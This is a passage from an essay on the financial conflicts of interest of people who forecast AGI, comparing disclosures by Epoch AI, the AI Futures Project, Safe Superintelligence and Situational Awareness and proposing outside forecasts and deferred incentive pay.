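Funding disclosures can still help readers who are willing to do some arithmetic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, may be the best example among AI forecasting organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000, nearly all with dates and amounts. They add up to about $50 million, of which roughly 96% came from Coefficient Giving, so readers can see that losing this funder would hurt Epoch AI the most.

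The same list includes $200,000 from Aschenbrenner in January 2025, for a pilot of a new benchmark, and $100,000 from Carl Shulman in 2023. Anyone who checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts against Epoch AI's data can therefore learn that he paid for some of its work. Epoch AI also names clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater, though not what they paid, and says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

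| Organisation | Who funds it | Amounts | AI investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Names its larger donors and clients | Nearly all larger donations, no client fees | Discloses that it owns AI shares, but not how many |
| AI Futures Project | Names one fund, but not its major individual donor | Announced totals in 2025 | Its staff page doesn't mention any |
| Safe Superintelligence | Has named some investors | Some funding rounds, but not Nvidia's | Sutskever confirmed his OpenAI stake in court |
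| Situational Awareness | Some backers are known | Fund size in regulatory filings | American shares in quarterly filings, other holdings in letters to investors |

Sutskever and Aschenbrenner have disclosed much of this because a court or a regulator required it. The two companies have less reason than a nonprofit to publish their finances, but their founders could say what they own whenever they forecast AGI in public.

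The AI Futures Project's missing disclosures would be the simplest to add. It could publish how much its major donor gave and whether the money came from AI shares, even if the donor wants to stay anonymous. Its biography of Kokotajlo doesn't mention OpenAI equity, so readers can't tell from it whether he still has any. The group has disclosed a conflict before, noting in 2025 that Jonas Vollmer, then its chief operating officer, also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation.

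### Forecasters with no share in the outcome

A founder could also publish forecasts by people who gain nothing from his venture. *AI 2027* did this by including FutureSearch's later dates for a superhuman coder alongside its authors' own. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic moved towards those dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. Readers could see how far the authors' forecasts were from an outside one and when the gap changed. FutureSearch sells forecasts and benefits from publicity, but its business doesn't depend on AGI coming early.

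People who run AI companies often give earlier dates than outsiders do. A two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay quotes Elon Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as seeing about a 50% chance of it by 2030. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very strong record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. In February 2026, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

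Their stakes might explain the gap, but so might their knowledge. Musk and Hassabis can see models that their companies haven't released. Readers who listened only to people with no stake in AI companies would exclude nearly everyone who has watched the newest systems do research. Outsiders can miss a lot. The forecasters in the AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The companies' own finance departments would probably have come closer.

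The sensible compromise is for insiders to supply the data and outsiders to make the forecast, because insiders can misjudge their own market. The mortgage managers were as close to theirs as anyone and still bought houses before the crash. METR's study of Anthropic was a step toward this arrangement, although Anthropic decided what outsiders could see.

Insiders could keep forecasting if they accepted stakes that lose value when they are wrong. For example, a fund manager could wait several years for his performance fee. Suppose a $100 fund gains 50% in its first year and loses 50% in its second. A manager who takes 20% of the first year's profit collects $10, and his investors end up with $70. If he had to wait until the end of the second year, he would get nothing and his investors would have $75.

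Tying pay directly to an AGI date is riskier. A laboratory head who lost his shares unless superintelligence arrived by 2030 would have a reason to cut corners on safety, or to announce that an ordinary model was superintelligent. The same contract would be safer for the director of a forecasting nonprofit, who can do little to make AGI arrive sooner. Someone other than the director would still have to judge whether AGI had arrived.
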